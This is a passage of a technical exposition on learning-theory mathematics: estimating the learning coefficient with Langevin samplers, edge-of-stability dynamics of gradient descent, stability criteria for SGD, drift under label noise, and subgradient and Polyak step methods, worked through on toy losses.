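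### Estimating λ by sampling

For a trained network nobody can compute λ exactly, but the volume law suggests an estimate. Draw parameter settings near the trained solution w* with probability proportional to

exp(−Nβ L(w) − ½γ‖w − w*‖²)

where L is now the average training loss, β is an inverse temperature, usually 1/log N, and γ controls how tightly the samples stay around w*. The estimate is

λ̂ = Nβ (average sampled loss − L(w*))

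If V(ε) grows like ε^λ, the volume of parameters with loss near ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). The sampler therefore draws losses near ε with probability proportional to ε^(λ−1)e^(−Nβε). The mean loss is then λ/(Nβ), and multiplying it by Nβ gives λ. Watanabe proved that this estimate is unbiased as N grows, under technical conditions that include a bounded parameter region.

The samples usually come from *stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (SGLD), which takes gradient steps on random batches of examples and adds Gaussian noise to each step. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) sets the strength γ so that the samples cover the volume around the minimum without reaching neighbouring minima.

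The choice of γ also affects how much low-curvature directions contribute to the estimate. With a perfect sampler, a direction with curvature κ contributes ½κ/(κ + γ/(Nβ)). For N = 10⁶ and γ = 1, a direction with κ = 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ contributes half as much as a steep one, and a direction with κ = 10⁻⁷ contributes less than a hundredth as much. Two runs with different N or γ can therefore give different estimates at the same minimum, even if both sample perfectly.

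### How accurate the samplers are

*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) tested five samplers on deep linear networks, for which Aoyagi and others have derived exact values of λ. The largest networks had about 100 million parameters. Each run used N = 10⁶ and took 50,000 steps, of which only the last 5,000 were kept.

Every sampler had an average error near zero at some step size, but many plain SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. Two variants that rescale each parameter's step by its recent gradients, as the optimisers RMSProp and Adam do, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes. They also ranked the networks by λ more reliably in the larger models, which matters for tracking changes during training.

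The errors depended on how degenerate the fit was. In networks of up to about 10,000 parameters, SGLD was accurate at typical exact fits but underestimated λ at the most degenerate ones. The RMSProp and Adam variants overestimated λ at the typical fits, and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this. When the step size was too large, the RMSProp variant failed obviously, giving estimates orders of magnitude above the theoretical maximum of p/2. SGLD could return wrong but plausible estimates, which is worse when the true λ is unknown.

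The benchmark consists of deep linear networks, where λ always equals half the local codimension of the zero-loss set (the dimension of the parameter space minus that of the set). It therefore omits an important kind of degeneracy, found in losses such as x⁴, which has codimension 1 but λ = 1/4.

Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues tested SGLD on more extreme cases, two-parameter networks with squared activations that reuse the same weights in every layer. The exact λ falls from 3/4 at depth 1 to 3/124 at depth 5. SGLD underestimated it every time, by 9.7% at depth 1 and 75.2% at depth 5. They used one fixed setting of the sampler, so tuning might reduce these errors. The errors probably arose because the chain had not spread out far enough. At depth 5 the loss grows like the 62nd power of the distance from the origin in most directions, so it stays negligible until the distance is close to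 1. But the noise in 10,000 steps at their step size moves each parameter by only about 0.3.

The estimate can also be wrong if training stopped short of a minimum, because the sampler can move to nearby points with lower loss. The estimate can then even be negative. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes a different measure of local volume, partly so that it also applies away from minima. This measure needs only a few samples, whereas SGLD estimates take many passes through the data to converge.

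No theorem yet guarantees that these samplers work near degenerate minima. Existing proofs for SGLD require the gradient to grow at most linearly with distance, and Hitchcock and Hoogland show that this condition fails for linear networks with two or more layers.

### Whether λ predicts where gradient descent goes

For Bayesian statistics the role of λ is a theorem. The posterior probability of a region around a minimum w* is proportional to

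e^(−N L(w*)) · N^(−λ) · (log N)^(m−1)

up to a factor that stays bounded in probability. Among minima with equal training loss, the posterior therefore favours the smallest λ. In the regression example, the fits with λ = 7 and λ = 10.5 differ by a factor of about N^3.5, or 3 × 10¹⁰ for a thousand examples.

Gradient descent does not sample from a posterior, and *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, says the theory is exact only for Bayesian learning. But the survey considers gradient descent and Bayesian learning closer than they appear, because Khan and Rue derived stochastic gradient descent as an approximation to a Bayesian update rule. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, model the late stage of training as diffusion through a porous medium. They conclude that, for reasonable settings, stochastic gradient descent settles locally into a Bayesian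 posterior modified to account for which regions training can reach, and they report experiments that support this.

Wang and Murfet tried to use the connection to steer training. They trained transformers to classify bracket sequences, using data that two algorithms fit perfectly. One algorithm checks that the brackets nest properly, while the other checks only that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. Reweighting the data to raise λ for one algorithm changed the proportion of trained models that implemented each. This is evidence that λ is useful in practice, but reweighting also changes every gradient step, so the shift may have another cause. They call the link between the posterior and stochastic gradient descent a hypothesis.

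Near an exact fit of the averaged loss, Muta and Imaizumi bound the gap between training error and error on new data by a term proportional to √(2λ/N), plus terms that do not involve λ. This gives a use for λ that does not depend on Bayesian sampling. However, the bound gives λ no advantage over the Hessian's rank, because the proof first derives it with the rank in place of 2λ and then substitutes 2λ, which is larger.

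The main objection is that training can get stuck. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out that the order of the infinite-time and zero-noise limits matters. Sampling for an infinite time and then reducing the noise to zero gives the Bayesian answer, but removing the noise first gives gradient flow, which can stay in a local minimum forever.

The same thing happens among exact fits. Gradient flow on Graziani's loss ½a⁴b² conserves a² − 2b². If a² > 2b² at the start, it ends on the axis b = 0, where λ = 1/2. If a² < 2b², it ends on the axis a = 0, where λ = 1/4. With independent standard Gaussian starting values, about 39% of runs end on the axis b = 0, which has the larger λ. If the posterior uses this loss as its average loss, the share of its probability near that axis and away from the origin shrinks like N^(−1/4). The fraction of gradient flow runs that end there is the same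 for every N, because N does not affect the path.

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, therefore use λ only to identify which solutions the posterior prefers, and attribute the timing of any move between them to training dynamics. They studied grokking, or delayed generalisation, in networks with squared activations that learn addition modulo a prime, and found that estimates of λ during training tracked the onset of generalisation. This correlation supports using λ to monitor training, but it does not show that a lower λ caused the move between solutions.

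## Step size, stability and movement along the zero-loss set

Gradient flow can settle at any exact fit where its path ends. Gradient descent with a fixed step size cannot settle at some of these fits, because the loss around them is so steep that each step overshoots by more than the last. The step size therefore limits which exact fits training can reach. Long steps also move the parameters along the zero-loss set.

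### Stability when minima are not isolated

The textbook stability test requires every eigenvalue of I − ηH to have absolute value below 1. A non-isolated minimum always fails this test, because each flat direction gives an eigenvalue of exactly 1. Gradient descent does not undo a displacement along the zero-loss set, so an exact fit θ* on that set is not stable in the textbook sense.

Chemnitz and colleagues instead call θ* stable if, for every neighbourhood of θ* within the zero-loss set, the set of starting points from which gradient descent converges to a point in that neighbourhood has positive volume. Training from random initial weights then has a positive probability of converging to an exact fit within any given distance of θ*.

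The sharpness decides stability in this sense. Chemnitz and Engel (2025), in *Characterizing Dynamical Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Overparameterized Learning*, prove that θ* is stable if its sharpness is below 2/η and unstable if it is above. They assume that

- the Jacobian has rank n at every exact fit;
- the random start has probability zero of falling in a set exactly when that set has zero volume;
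- one update never sends a region of positive volume into a set of zero volume.

Without the last assumption, gradient descent from every starting point in some region could land in one step exactly on an unstable exact fit, where the gradient is zero, and so stay there.

The proof uses coordinates (v, w) near θ* in which the zero-loss set is w = 0. If the sharpness is below 2/η, each step multiplies ‖w‖ by at most some γ < 1 and changes v by at most a small multiple δ of ‖w‖. The total change in v is then at most δ‖w₀‖/(1 − γ), so gradient descent that starts near θ* ends near θ*. If the sharpness is above 2/η, the error grows in at least one direction, and the starting points from which gradient descent stays near θ* lie on a lower-dimensional surface, which has zero volume.

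For an isolated minimum, the condition that sharpness is at most 2/η is usually treated as a limit on the step size η. For a continuum of minima, Chemnitz and colleagues use the same condition to identify which minima gradient descent can reach with a given η, namely the exact fits with sharpness up to 2/η.

### Loss A with long steps

On the hyperbola ab = 1, the sharpness of loss A is a² + b². With η = ½, the stability limit 2/η is 4, so the stable part of the positive branch runs from (1.93, 0.52) to (0.52, 1.93), and that of the negative branch runs from (−1.93, −0.52) to (−0.52, −1.93). The lowest sharpness on the hyperbola is 2, at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so no exact fit is stable when η is above 1.

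A short calculation shows how long steps move the parameters along the curve. With residual r = ab − 1, one step replaces a by a − ηrb and b by b − ηra. Squaring both produces the same cross term, −2ηrab, which cancels in the difference:

new (a² − b²) = (1 − η²r²) · old (a² − b²)

On the hyperbola, a² + b² equals √((a² − b²)² + 4), so a smaller |a² − b²| gives a lower sharpness. Every step with r ≠ 0 and η|r| < √2 therefore moves the parameters towards exact fits of lower sharpness. This movement shrinks as the loss falls, since r² is twice the loss, and it also shrinks with the step size. Each step changes a² − b² by a fraction of order η², and convergence takes a number of steps of order 1/η, so the total change is of order η and vanishes in the limit of gradient flow.

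In the earlier run from (2, 0.6) with η = 0.1, a² − b² fell by only 0.06%. The run from the same start with η = ½ is different. The last column shows the sharpness of the exact fit that has the current value of a² − b².

| Step | Residual | Loss | a² − b² | Sharpness on the hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.0200 | 3.640 | 4.15 |
| 1 | −0.224 | 0.0251 | 3.604 | 4.12 |
| 5 | −0.248 | 0.0307 | 3.412 | 3.96 |
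| 10 | 0.164 | 0.0135 | 3.211 | 3.78 |
| 15 | −0.087 | 0.0038 | 3.139 | 3.72 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 3.118 | 3.70 |

The parameters jump across the hyperbola at every step. The jumps grow at first, and larger jumps reduce a² − b² faster. Once the sharpness falls below 4, the jumps shrink and the parameters converge to about (1.847, 0.541).

Starting in a sharper region can move the parameters much further. Chemnitz and colleagues plot a run with η = ½ from (2.5, 0.41), next to an exact fit of sharpness 6.4. (Their caption omits the factor ½ in the loss, but the stable arc in the plot is correct only with that factor.) The residual more than doubles at each of the first few steps. After eight steps the parameters are within 0.15 of the saddle at the origin, and they then converge very close to (−1, −1), on the other branch. The stability theorem rules out the region near the start as an endpoint,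 but it does not determine where the run ends.

### A normal form for long steps

MacDonald and Vidal (2026), in *Dynamics of Gradient Descent with Large Step Size*, describe the motion near the exact fits of lowest sharpness. Their result extends *Convergence Rates for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* from one residual to any number, and repairs a flawed proof in it. They use a coordinate x along the zero-loss set, a coordinate y for the steepest direction across it, and a vector z for the other n − 1 steep directions. In suitable coordinates, and up to higher-order terms, one step of gradient descent is

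x → x − ζy² ∇λ(x)

y → (1 − ηλ(x)) y + y³

z → (I − ηK(x)) z

Here λ(x) is the sharpness at the exact fit x, ζ is a positive coefficient, and the eigenvalues of K(x) are the other positive Hessian eigenvalues.

The equation for x describes gradient descent on the sharpness, with a step size proportional to y². It generalises the identity for loss A, where a² − b² shrinks in proportion to r². In the equation for y, the factor 1 − ηλ is close to −1, so y changes sign at every step. The y³ term has the opposite sign to −y, so it damps the oscillation, especially when the oscillation is large. The components in z decay.

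The theorem has four assumptions:

- The Jacobian has rank n at every exact fit.
- The largest Hessian eigenvalue differs from the second largest on at least part of the zero-loss set.
- Within that part, the exact fits of lowest sharpness form a smooth surface F, and the sharpness grows quadratically away from F along the zero-loss set. Gradient descent that starts close to F on a line through F in the steepest direction stays on that line.
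- A certain combination α of third and fourth derivatives of the loss is positive on F, and its first derivatives vanish there.

The sign of α determines whether the cubic term damps the oscillation. With one residual and η = 2/λ, α equals (L‴)²/L″ − L⁗/3, where the derivatives are taken along the steepest direction. For an exactly quadratic valley, α is zero, so nothing damps the oscillation and gradient descent diverges at step sizes above 2/λ. For loss A at (1, 1), L″ = 2, L‴ = 3√2 and L⁗ = 3, so α = 8.

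Let λ* be the sharpness on F. MacDonald and Vidal prove that there are three regimes for starts close to F with y ≠ 0.

**When η is below 2/λ\***, the oscillation may grow at first, but the sharpness at x falls below 2/η after a finite number of steps. The run then converges exponentially to an exact fit, which is sharper than the exact fits on F unless x started on F. The bound on the number of steps is proportional to 1/y₀², so a run that starts closer to the zero-loss set may take longer to become stable. The run in the table is an example of this case.

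**When η = 2/λ\***, the run converges to a point of F, but its distance from that point falls only like t^(−1/2). For loss A this happens at η = 1. For typical starts near (1, 1), the residual is then about 1/√(2t) in size, a² − b² is about √(2/t), and the loss is about 1/(4t), which is still 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ after 10,000 steps.

**When η is slightly above 2/λ\***, the run converges exponentially to a cycle of two points on either side of F, and the distance between them grows like √(ηλ\* − 2). For loss A the cycle lies on the line a = b, where the product of the two values of a is 1/η and the sum of their squares is 1 + 1/η. At η = 1.05 the parameters alternate between about (1.091, 1.091), where the loss is 0.018, and (0.873, 0.873), where it is 0.028. Every exact fit is unstable, but the parameters stay close to an exact fit.

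For still longer steps, MacDonald and Vidal cite earlier work that found longer cycles and chaos, and they leave the theory as an open problem. On the line a = b, the two-point cycle of loss A becomes unstable at η = √5 − 1, or about 1.24.

They also show that the assumptions hold for deep matrix factorisation, where a product of L matrices must equal a target, if no hidden layer is narrower than the output, the target has full row rank, and its largest singular value σ₁ is simple. On F, each of the L matrices contributes an equal factor σ₁^(1/L) to σ₁, so the sharpness is Lσ₁^(2−2/L). The matrices can split the smaller singular values in many ways without changing the sharpness. For two 2-by-2 matrices, the parameter space has eight dimensions, the zero-loss set four and F two, so even minimising sharpness exactly would not single out one solution. The full-rank condition excludes the excess-rank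 problems in which gradient descent converges slowly.

MacDonald and Vidal's experiments used three 2-by-2 factors and five runs in each regime. Below the threshold, the distance to the zero-loss set rose and then fell exponentially, and the runs ended away from F. At the threshold, the runs followed the t^(−1/2) law. Above it, all five converged to the cycle at the same exponential rate. These results confirm the theory in a problem with 12 parameters, starting near F. MacDonald and Vidal do not think the theory explains the earlier stages of neural network training.

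### Training at the edge of stability

The limit 2/η also appears in network training long before the loss reaches zero. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained networks with full-batch gradient descent and found that the sharpness kept rising while it was below 2/η, which they call *progressive sharpening*. Loss A shows a mild version, since its sharpness is 1 at the origin and at least 2 on the hyperbola.

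One of their networks had two hidden layers of 200 tanh units and was trained on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. With η = 0.01 the limit is 200. When the sharpness passed 200, the parameters began to oscillate along the steepest direction, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked. The sharpness then stayed at or just above 200. Training did not diverge, and the loss fluctuated from step to step but kept falling over long periods. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the *edge of stability*.

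In another run, they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 after 6,000 steps. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped only at the edge of stability for the new step size. This is good evidence that the step size, not the shape of the loss alone, was limiting the sharpness. Using a step size small enough to stay stable throughout training is often impractical. When they trained a VGG network (a standard image classifier) on CIFAR-10 with near-infinitesimal steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6, so the step size would have to be below 0.0009 to stay stable throughout.

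With Polyak momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one, the limit becomes (2 + 2β)/η, and the sharpness levelled off at that value. Under cross-entropy the sharpness usually drops late in training, because the second derivatives of that loss shrink as the classifier becomes confident.

The stability theorem applies to the exact fits where training can end, but these measurements were taken at points with positive loss. So the theorem does not explain why the sharpness rises, or why the loss keeps falling after the sharpness stops rising.

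### Stochastic gradient descent

*Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) computes each step from a random batch of training examples. Now let the loss be the average of the n per-example losses ½rᵢ², and let gᵢ be the gradient of the i-th prediction. At an exact fit, the Hessian is then the average of the matrices gᵢgᵢᵀ.

At an exact fit every rᵢ is zero, so the gradient of every batch is zero. Sampling noise therefore disappears as the parameters approach the zero-loss set. With batches of one example, a small error e changes according to

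e → (I − ηgᵢgᵢᵀ) e

where i is random. The step multiplies the component of e along gᵢ by 1 − η‖gᵢ‖² and leaves the perpendicular components alone. After t steps, the error is a product of t random matrices applied to the initial error.

The *Lyapunov exponent* χ is the long-run average growth rate of the logarithm of that product's norm, restricted to directions perpendicular to the zero-loss set. It has the same value for almost every sequence of examples. Chemnitz and Engel prove that SGD can converge arbitrarily close to θ*, with positive probability, if χ < 0, and cannot if χ > 0. Besides their assumptions for gradient descent, they require that the examples do not split into two groups with mutually perpendicular gradients, and that no ‖gᵢ‖² equals 1/η, where one step would erase a component of the error, or 2/η, where it would only reverse that component's sign.

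The proof of instability uses a quantity that behaves like ‖w‖^(−p) for a small p > 0, where w is the displacement from the zero-loss set. When χ > 0, the expected value of this quantity falls by a constant factor per step for as long as the run stays in a small neighbourhood of θ*. But the quantity cannot approach zero while w is small, so the run must eventually leave that neighbourhood.

If only one direction is steep and example i has curvature hᵢ along it, then χ is the average of log|1 − ηhᵢ|. *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives this criterion. In higher dimensions, χ usually has to be estimated numerically.

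### Typical runs and average runs

Much of the literature uses a different criterion, *mean-square stability*, which requires the expected squared error to stay bounded. The two criteria can disagree widely, as a two-example version of loss A shows. The model predicts abx on input x, the inputs are √½ and √(3/2), and the targets equal the inputs. The model fits both examples everywhere on the hyperbola ab = 1, and the average loss is exactly A. With s = a² + b², the two examples have curvatures s/2 and 3s/2 across the hyperbola, so each step multiplies a small error by 1 − ηs/2 or 1 − 3ηs/2, with equal probability.

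| Method and criterion | Exact fits are stable when |
|---|---|
| SGD, mean-square | s ≤ 1.6/η |
| Gradient descent | s < 2/η |
| SGD, Lyapunov exponent | s < 2.67/η |

By the Lyapunov criterion, SGD can settle at exact fits that are too sharp for gradient descent. At ηs = 2.4, gradient descent multiplies the error by −1.4 per step. SGD multiplies it by −0.2 or −2.6, depending on which example it draws, so one step of each kind roughly halves its size. In a typical run of 20 steps, ten of each kind, the error falls to 0.14% of its initial value. But the mean squared error grows by a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁰. Most of that growth comes from the one run in a million that draws the steeper example 20 times in a row and multiplies its error by 2 × 10⁸.

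Those rare runs occur in the linear approximation, but on the real loss a run with such large errors would leave the neighbourhood of θ* and might settle elsewhere. The Lyapunov exponent therefore determines whether training can end at θ* at all, while mean-square stability is closer to a test of whether runs that start near θ* reliably stay there.

*Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD* (Mulayoff and Michaeli, 2023) gives the exact limit on the step size for mean-square stability at any batch size B. This limit equals that of a method that at each step uses a single random example with probability (n − B)/(B(n − 1)) and the whole training set otherwise. For large n that probability is about 1/B, so even moderate batches behave much like gradient descent. If the training set above had 500 copies of each example, the limit on ηs would be 1.6 for single examples and 1.95 for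 batches of ten.

They prove that a smaller batch can never raise the mean-square limit, but in the two-example problem it raises the Lyapunov limit from 2 to 2.67. The Lyapunov criterion can also give more than one interval of stable step sizes, which the mean-square criterion never does. For example, with squared inputs of 0.1 and 1.9 in place of ½ and 3/2, exact fits are stable for ηs up to 1.12 and again between 9.41 and 10.53.

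Ziyin and colleagues point out that the Lyapunov exponent can be negative even at a saddle, if the gradient of every example vanishes there. Suppose the model ab has two examples with input 1 and targets 1 and −0.8. The origin is a saddle of the average loss, and gradient descent moves away from it. With η = 0.9, an SGD step near the origin multiplies a + b by 1.9 and a − b by 0.1 if it samples the first example, or by 0.28 and 1.72 if it samples the second. The product of the two factors is below 1 for both a + b and a − b, so SGD can converge to the saddle.

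### The trace condition

Wu and Su (2023), in *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove that an exact fit can be mean-square stable with batches of one example only if the trace of its Hessian, which is the sum of the eigenvalues, is at most 2/η. An earlier bound by other authors was weaker by a factor of p, the number of parameters.

A bound that Mulayoff and Michaeli give leads to the same condition. Let the initial error point in a random direction perpendicular to the zero-loss set. The expected squared error after one step then changes in proportion to

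η² · average of ‖gᵢ‖⁴ − 2η · average of ‖gᵢ‖²

If this is positive, the expected squared error also grows in the long run, because the linear map from one step's second moments to the next is symmetric. Stability therefore requires η ≤ 2 · avg(‖gᵢ‖²) / avg(‖gᵢ‖⁴). The average of ‖gᵢ‖² is the trace, and the average of ‖gᵢ‖⁴ is at least the square of the trace because an average of squares is at least the square of the average. So η must be at most 2 divided by the trace.

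Stability of gradient descent limits only the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. If a Hessian has 100 equal positive eigenvalues, gradient descent allows each to be as large as 2/η, but mean-square stability of SGD allows at most 0.02/η. Wu and Su show that this difference matters for *diagonal linear networks*, which are linear models whose coefficients are products of parameters. In these networks the trace is roughly the sum of the absolute coefficients, and bounding it guarantees good predictions on new data. Bounding the largest eigenvalue limits only the largest coefficient, which is too weak to give that guarantee. For larger batches, Wu, Wang and Su prove that stability limits the Hessian's Frobenius norm (the root of the sum of squared eigenvalues) to a constant times √B/η.

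The trace condition is necessary but not sufficient for mean-square stability. In the two-example problem, it allows s up to 2/η, above the exact mean-square limit of 1.6/η. It does not apply to the Lyapunov criterion, which SGD meets in the same problem at traces up to 2.67/η.

### What settles at 2/η under SGD

In *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) define *batch sharpness* as the curvature of a batch's own loss along that batch's gradient, averaged over batches with each weighted by its squared gradient norm. When they trained a network with SGD on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, batch sharpness rose to 2/η and stayed there for every batch size and step size they tried. The sharpness of the full loss levelled off lower, and lower still for smaller batches. Cohen and colleagues had already noted that the sharpness of the full loss does not settle at 2/η during SGD training.

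Making the steps longer or the batches smaller partway through training caused large spikes only if batch sharpness had already reached 2/η, which is evidence that this value marks a real stability limit. Close to zero loss in the two-example problem, batch sharpness is 1.4s, so it reaches 2/η at s = 1.43/η. That is somewhat below the mean-square limit and well below the Lyapunov limit.

### Label noise keeps the parameters moving

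Ordinary SGD stops moving at an exact fit because its noise vanishes there. Label noise adds a fresh random error of +δ or −δ to the target at each step, so the step is never zero. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) shows that the parameters then drift slowly along the zero-loss set towards a lower Hessian trace.

For loss A, the drift follows from the identity for a² − b², with r replaced by the noisy residual. Near the hyperbola that residual is close to ±δ, so each step multiplies a² − b² by about 1 − η²δ². With η = δ = 0.1, a² − b² halves about every 6,900 steps. Parameters that start at (2, ½), where the sharpness is 4.25, would stay there without label noise, but with it the sharpness falls to about 2.7 after 6,900 steps and eventually gets close to 2.

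In general, the noise makes the parameters jitter across the zero-loss set. In a direction with curvature κ, the noise has variance δ²κ and the pull back towards the set is proportional to κ, so κ cancels and the jitter has variance of about ηδ²/2 in every steep direction. This raises the average loss by ηδ²/4 times the trace of the Hessian. Gradient descent on this extra loss moves the parameters along the set by η²δ²/4 times the gradient of the trace at each step, which for loss A gives exactly the rate above.

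The movement is of order η² per step, so going a fixed distance takes about 1/η² steps. Li and colleagues prove that over that many steps, as η tends to zero, the path of SGD with label noise converges to gradient flow on the trace of the Hessian within the zero-loss set. Earlier analysis covered only about η^(−1.6) steps, over which the total movement vanishes in the limit. Their theorem assumes the Morse-Bott property, so it does not cover crossings or the surplus flat directions of spare neurons.

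They apply it to a linear model with d coefficients, each written as a difference of two squares, u² − v². If only k of the true coefficients are non-zero, SGD with label noise recovers them from about k·log d examples, even from a large initialization. Gradient descent from the same initialization needs a number of examples proportional to d.

Label noise keeps the steps from shrinking by adding randomness. A loss with a kink at zero can have the same effect without randomness, because its gradient stays large right up to the zero-loss set.

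## Gradient descent on losses with a kink at zero

The gradient of test loss C = |ab − 1| is the gradient of loss A with the residual ab − 1 replaced by its sign. Its length, √(a² + b²), does not shrink to zero as the fit improves. C has no gradient on the hyperbola ab = 1, so Clarke subgradients replace it there.

### Subgradients

A *Clarke subgradient* is any member of the Clarke subdifferential, the set of all limits of gradients at nearby points and all weighted averages of those limits. For |x| at zero, the nearby gradients are −1 and 1, so every number from −1 to 1 is a subgradient. Where a function is continuously differentiable, its gradient is the only subgradient. The *subgradient method* is gradient descent with any subgradient in place of the gradient.

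Many losses have the form h(F(θ)), where F is the smooth map from parameters to outputs and h is a convex function with kinks. Davis, Drusvyatskiy and Paquette (2017) recall in *The nonsmooth landscape of phase retrieval* that the usual chain rule holds for these losses, so the subgradients are the vectors Jᵀv, where J is the Jacobian of F at θ and v is a subgradient of h at F(θ). On the hyperbola, the subgradients of C are the vectors s·(b, a) for every s between −1 and 1.

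If the model also has kinks, the chain rule yields a set that contains the subgradients but can also contain other vectors, as *On the Effective Number of Linear Regions in Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (2022) explains. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x and has slope 1 everywhere. Software that sets ReLU's slope at zero to 0 returns a derivative of 0 at x = 0, which is not a subgradient of this function.

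### A constant step never settles

On |x|, each step of size η moves x by η towards zero. Once |x| is below η, the next step overshoots, and x then alternates between cη and −(1 − c)η for some c between 0 and 1. *Nonconvex Robust Low-rank Matrix Recovery* (2018) gives an example with step size 0.02, where x starts at 0.01 and alternates between 0.01 and −0.01 forever. The average loss is η/2, so a smaller step size brings x closer to the minimum but does not make it converge.

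The gradient of |x| has size 1 at every point the run visits, so a rule that stops training when the gradient is small never triggers. The stability test from smooth analysis also fails, because the second derivative is zero at these points and the sharpness is therefore below 2/η for any η. Arora, Li and Panigrahi (2022), in *Understanding Gradient Descent on Edge of Stability in Deep Learning*, use this example to argue for testing the largest curvature along the whole step. Under that test, a step across the kink counts as unstable.

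### Loss C along the hyperbola

One step on C replaces a by a − ηsb and b by b − ηsa, where s is the sign of the residual. As with loss A, the cross terms cancel in the difference of squares:

new (a² − b²) = (1 − η²) · old (a² − b²)

For A the factor was 1 − η²r², which tends to 1 as the residual r shrinks. For C it is the same at every step, however small the loss, so the movement towards exact fits of lower sharpness does not fade. (Sharpness along the hyperbola here means that of A, which is a² + b².)

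On A, gradient descent from (2, 0.6) with η = 0.1 changed a² − b² by 0.06% in total and then stopped. On C, with the same start and step size, the loss at the first five points is 0.200, 0.224, 0.176, 0.239 and 0.153, and it continues to oscillate. a² − b² falls from 3.64 to 1.33 after 100 steps and 0.49 after 200. The sharpness at the exact fit with the same a² − b² falls from 4.15 to 2.40 and then to 2.06, close to its minimum of 2.

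With η = 0.1, the loss hovers around ½η(a² + b²), which is about 0.1 near (1, 1), and a² − b² takes about 69 steps to halve. With η = 0.01, the loss would hover around 0.01, but a² − b² would take about 6,900 steps to halve.

### The square root of the loss and normalised gradient descent

Arora and colleagues prove that the same thing happens for a wide class of smooth losses L under either of two changes:

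- gradient descent with a constant step size on √L, which for loss A is C/√2;
- *normalised gradient descent* on L, which divides the gradient by its length, so that every step has length η.

Neither update is defined on the zero-loss set, where both formulas become zero divided by zero. Near the set, the update's direction depends on the side from which the parameters approach it.

For small η, the parameters first follow gradient flow for about 1/η steps, until their distance from the zero-loss set is of order η. Then, for about 1/η² steps, they jump back and forth across the set along the steepest direction while drifting slowly towards lower sharpness.

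A quadratic loss shows why the jumps line up with the steepest direction. Normalised gradient descent multiplies the coordinate with curvature λᵢ by 1 − ηλᵢ/‖∇L‖. Suppose nearly all the displacement is already along the steepest direction, which has curvature λ. The distance in that direction then alternates between cη and (1 − c)η, as on |x|. Over two steps, a coordinate with curvature κλ, where κ < 1, is multiplied by

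1 − κ(1 − κ) / (c(1 − c))

At c = ½ this factor equals (1 − 2κ)², which is below 1, so the coordinate shrinks. If c is close to 0 or 1 (below 0.14 or above 0.86 for κ = 0.4), the factor is below −1 and the coordinate grows. Arora and colleagues prove that on an exact quadratic the iterates still eventually line up with the steepest direction, provided their component along it never vanishes.

Let Φ(θ) be the exact fit that gradient flow reaches from θ. A small move along the gradient does not change Φ to first order, so the drift in Φ is of order η² per step. With normalised gradient descent, Φ moves by −η²/4 times the gradient of the log-sharpness along the zero-loss set. With gradient descent on √L, it moves by −η²/8 times the gradient of the sharpness itself along that set. For loss A, the second formula implies that a² − b² shrinks by a fraction η²/2 per step. This agrees with the identity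 for C, because a step of size η on √A is a step of size η/√2 on C.

The theorem needs several assumptions:

- L has four continuous derivatives and the Morse-Bott property along the zero-loss set.
- The largest Hessian eigenvalue is strictly larger than the second everywhere on that set.
- The second phase starts with a displacement along the steepest direction of order η, not smaller.
- The algorithm occasionally adds random noise of order η¹⁰⁰.

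The last two assumptions deal with the unstable values of c. On a loss that is only approximately quadratic, c can drift into the unstable range, where the motion becomes chaotic. Arora and colleagues regard the noise as a limitation of their proof, and their experiments matched the predictions without noise. The theorem describes T/η² steps for a fixed T as η tends to zero. The parameters stay at a distance of order η from the set, so the theorem does not prove convergence to an exact fit.

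Caporali, Altschuler and Hanin (2026), in *A new algorithmic approach for finding flat minima*, obtain both flattening and convergence by taking smaller steps as the parameters approach the set. They multiply Polyak's step size L/‖∇L‖² by 4 and by a damping factor e^(−κL), with κ ≥ 0 chosen by the user. On a quadratic loss in one variable, a step without damping moves the parameter to the other side of the minimum, at the same distance from it. With enough damping, the distance to the set falls like 1/√k after k steps. The drift per step is proportional to the squared distance, so it falls like 1/k. Since the sum of 1/k diverges, the shrinking steps do not limit how far the parameters can drift. On loss A from (2, 1), their damped runs moved towards (1, 1), and stronger damping gave faster convergence to the hyperbola but less movement along it.

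They also fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 for 400 steps on Wikipedia text. The sharpness started at 1,475 and ended at 27 with their method, 486 with the standard optimiser AdamW, and 1,977 with normalised gradient descent. They attribute this increase to a quirk of GPT-2, since normalised gradient descent did well in some of their other experiments. Neither theory covers this test, because cross-entropy has no exact fit.

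### Linear growth and shrinking steps

Gradient descent with a constant step size keeps moving on C because the gradient does not shrink. The same property gives fast convergence if the step size shrinks, as Polyak's step size L/‖g‖² does. Here g is a subgradient. At (2, 1), the residual of C is 1 and the gradient is (1, 2), so the step size is 1/5 and the new point is (1.8, 0.6), where the residual is 0.08. The next two steps reduce it to 0.0005 and then 2 × 10⁻⁸.

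Orabona and D'Orazio (2025), in *New Perspectives on the Polyak Stepsize*, explain the adaptivity of Polyak's method by rewriting it as a subgradient method on half the squared loss, with step size 1/‖g‖², where g is the subgradient of the original loss. Since A is half the square of C, Polyak's method on C is gradient descent on A with step size 1/(a² + b²). The run from (2, 1) converges too quickly to move far along the hyperbola and ends near (1.787, 0.560), where the sharpness is still about 3.5.

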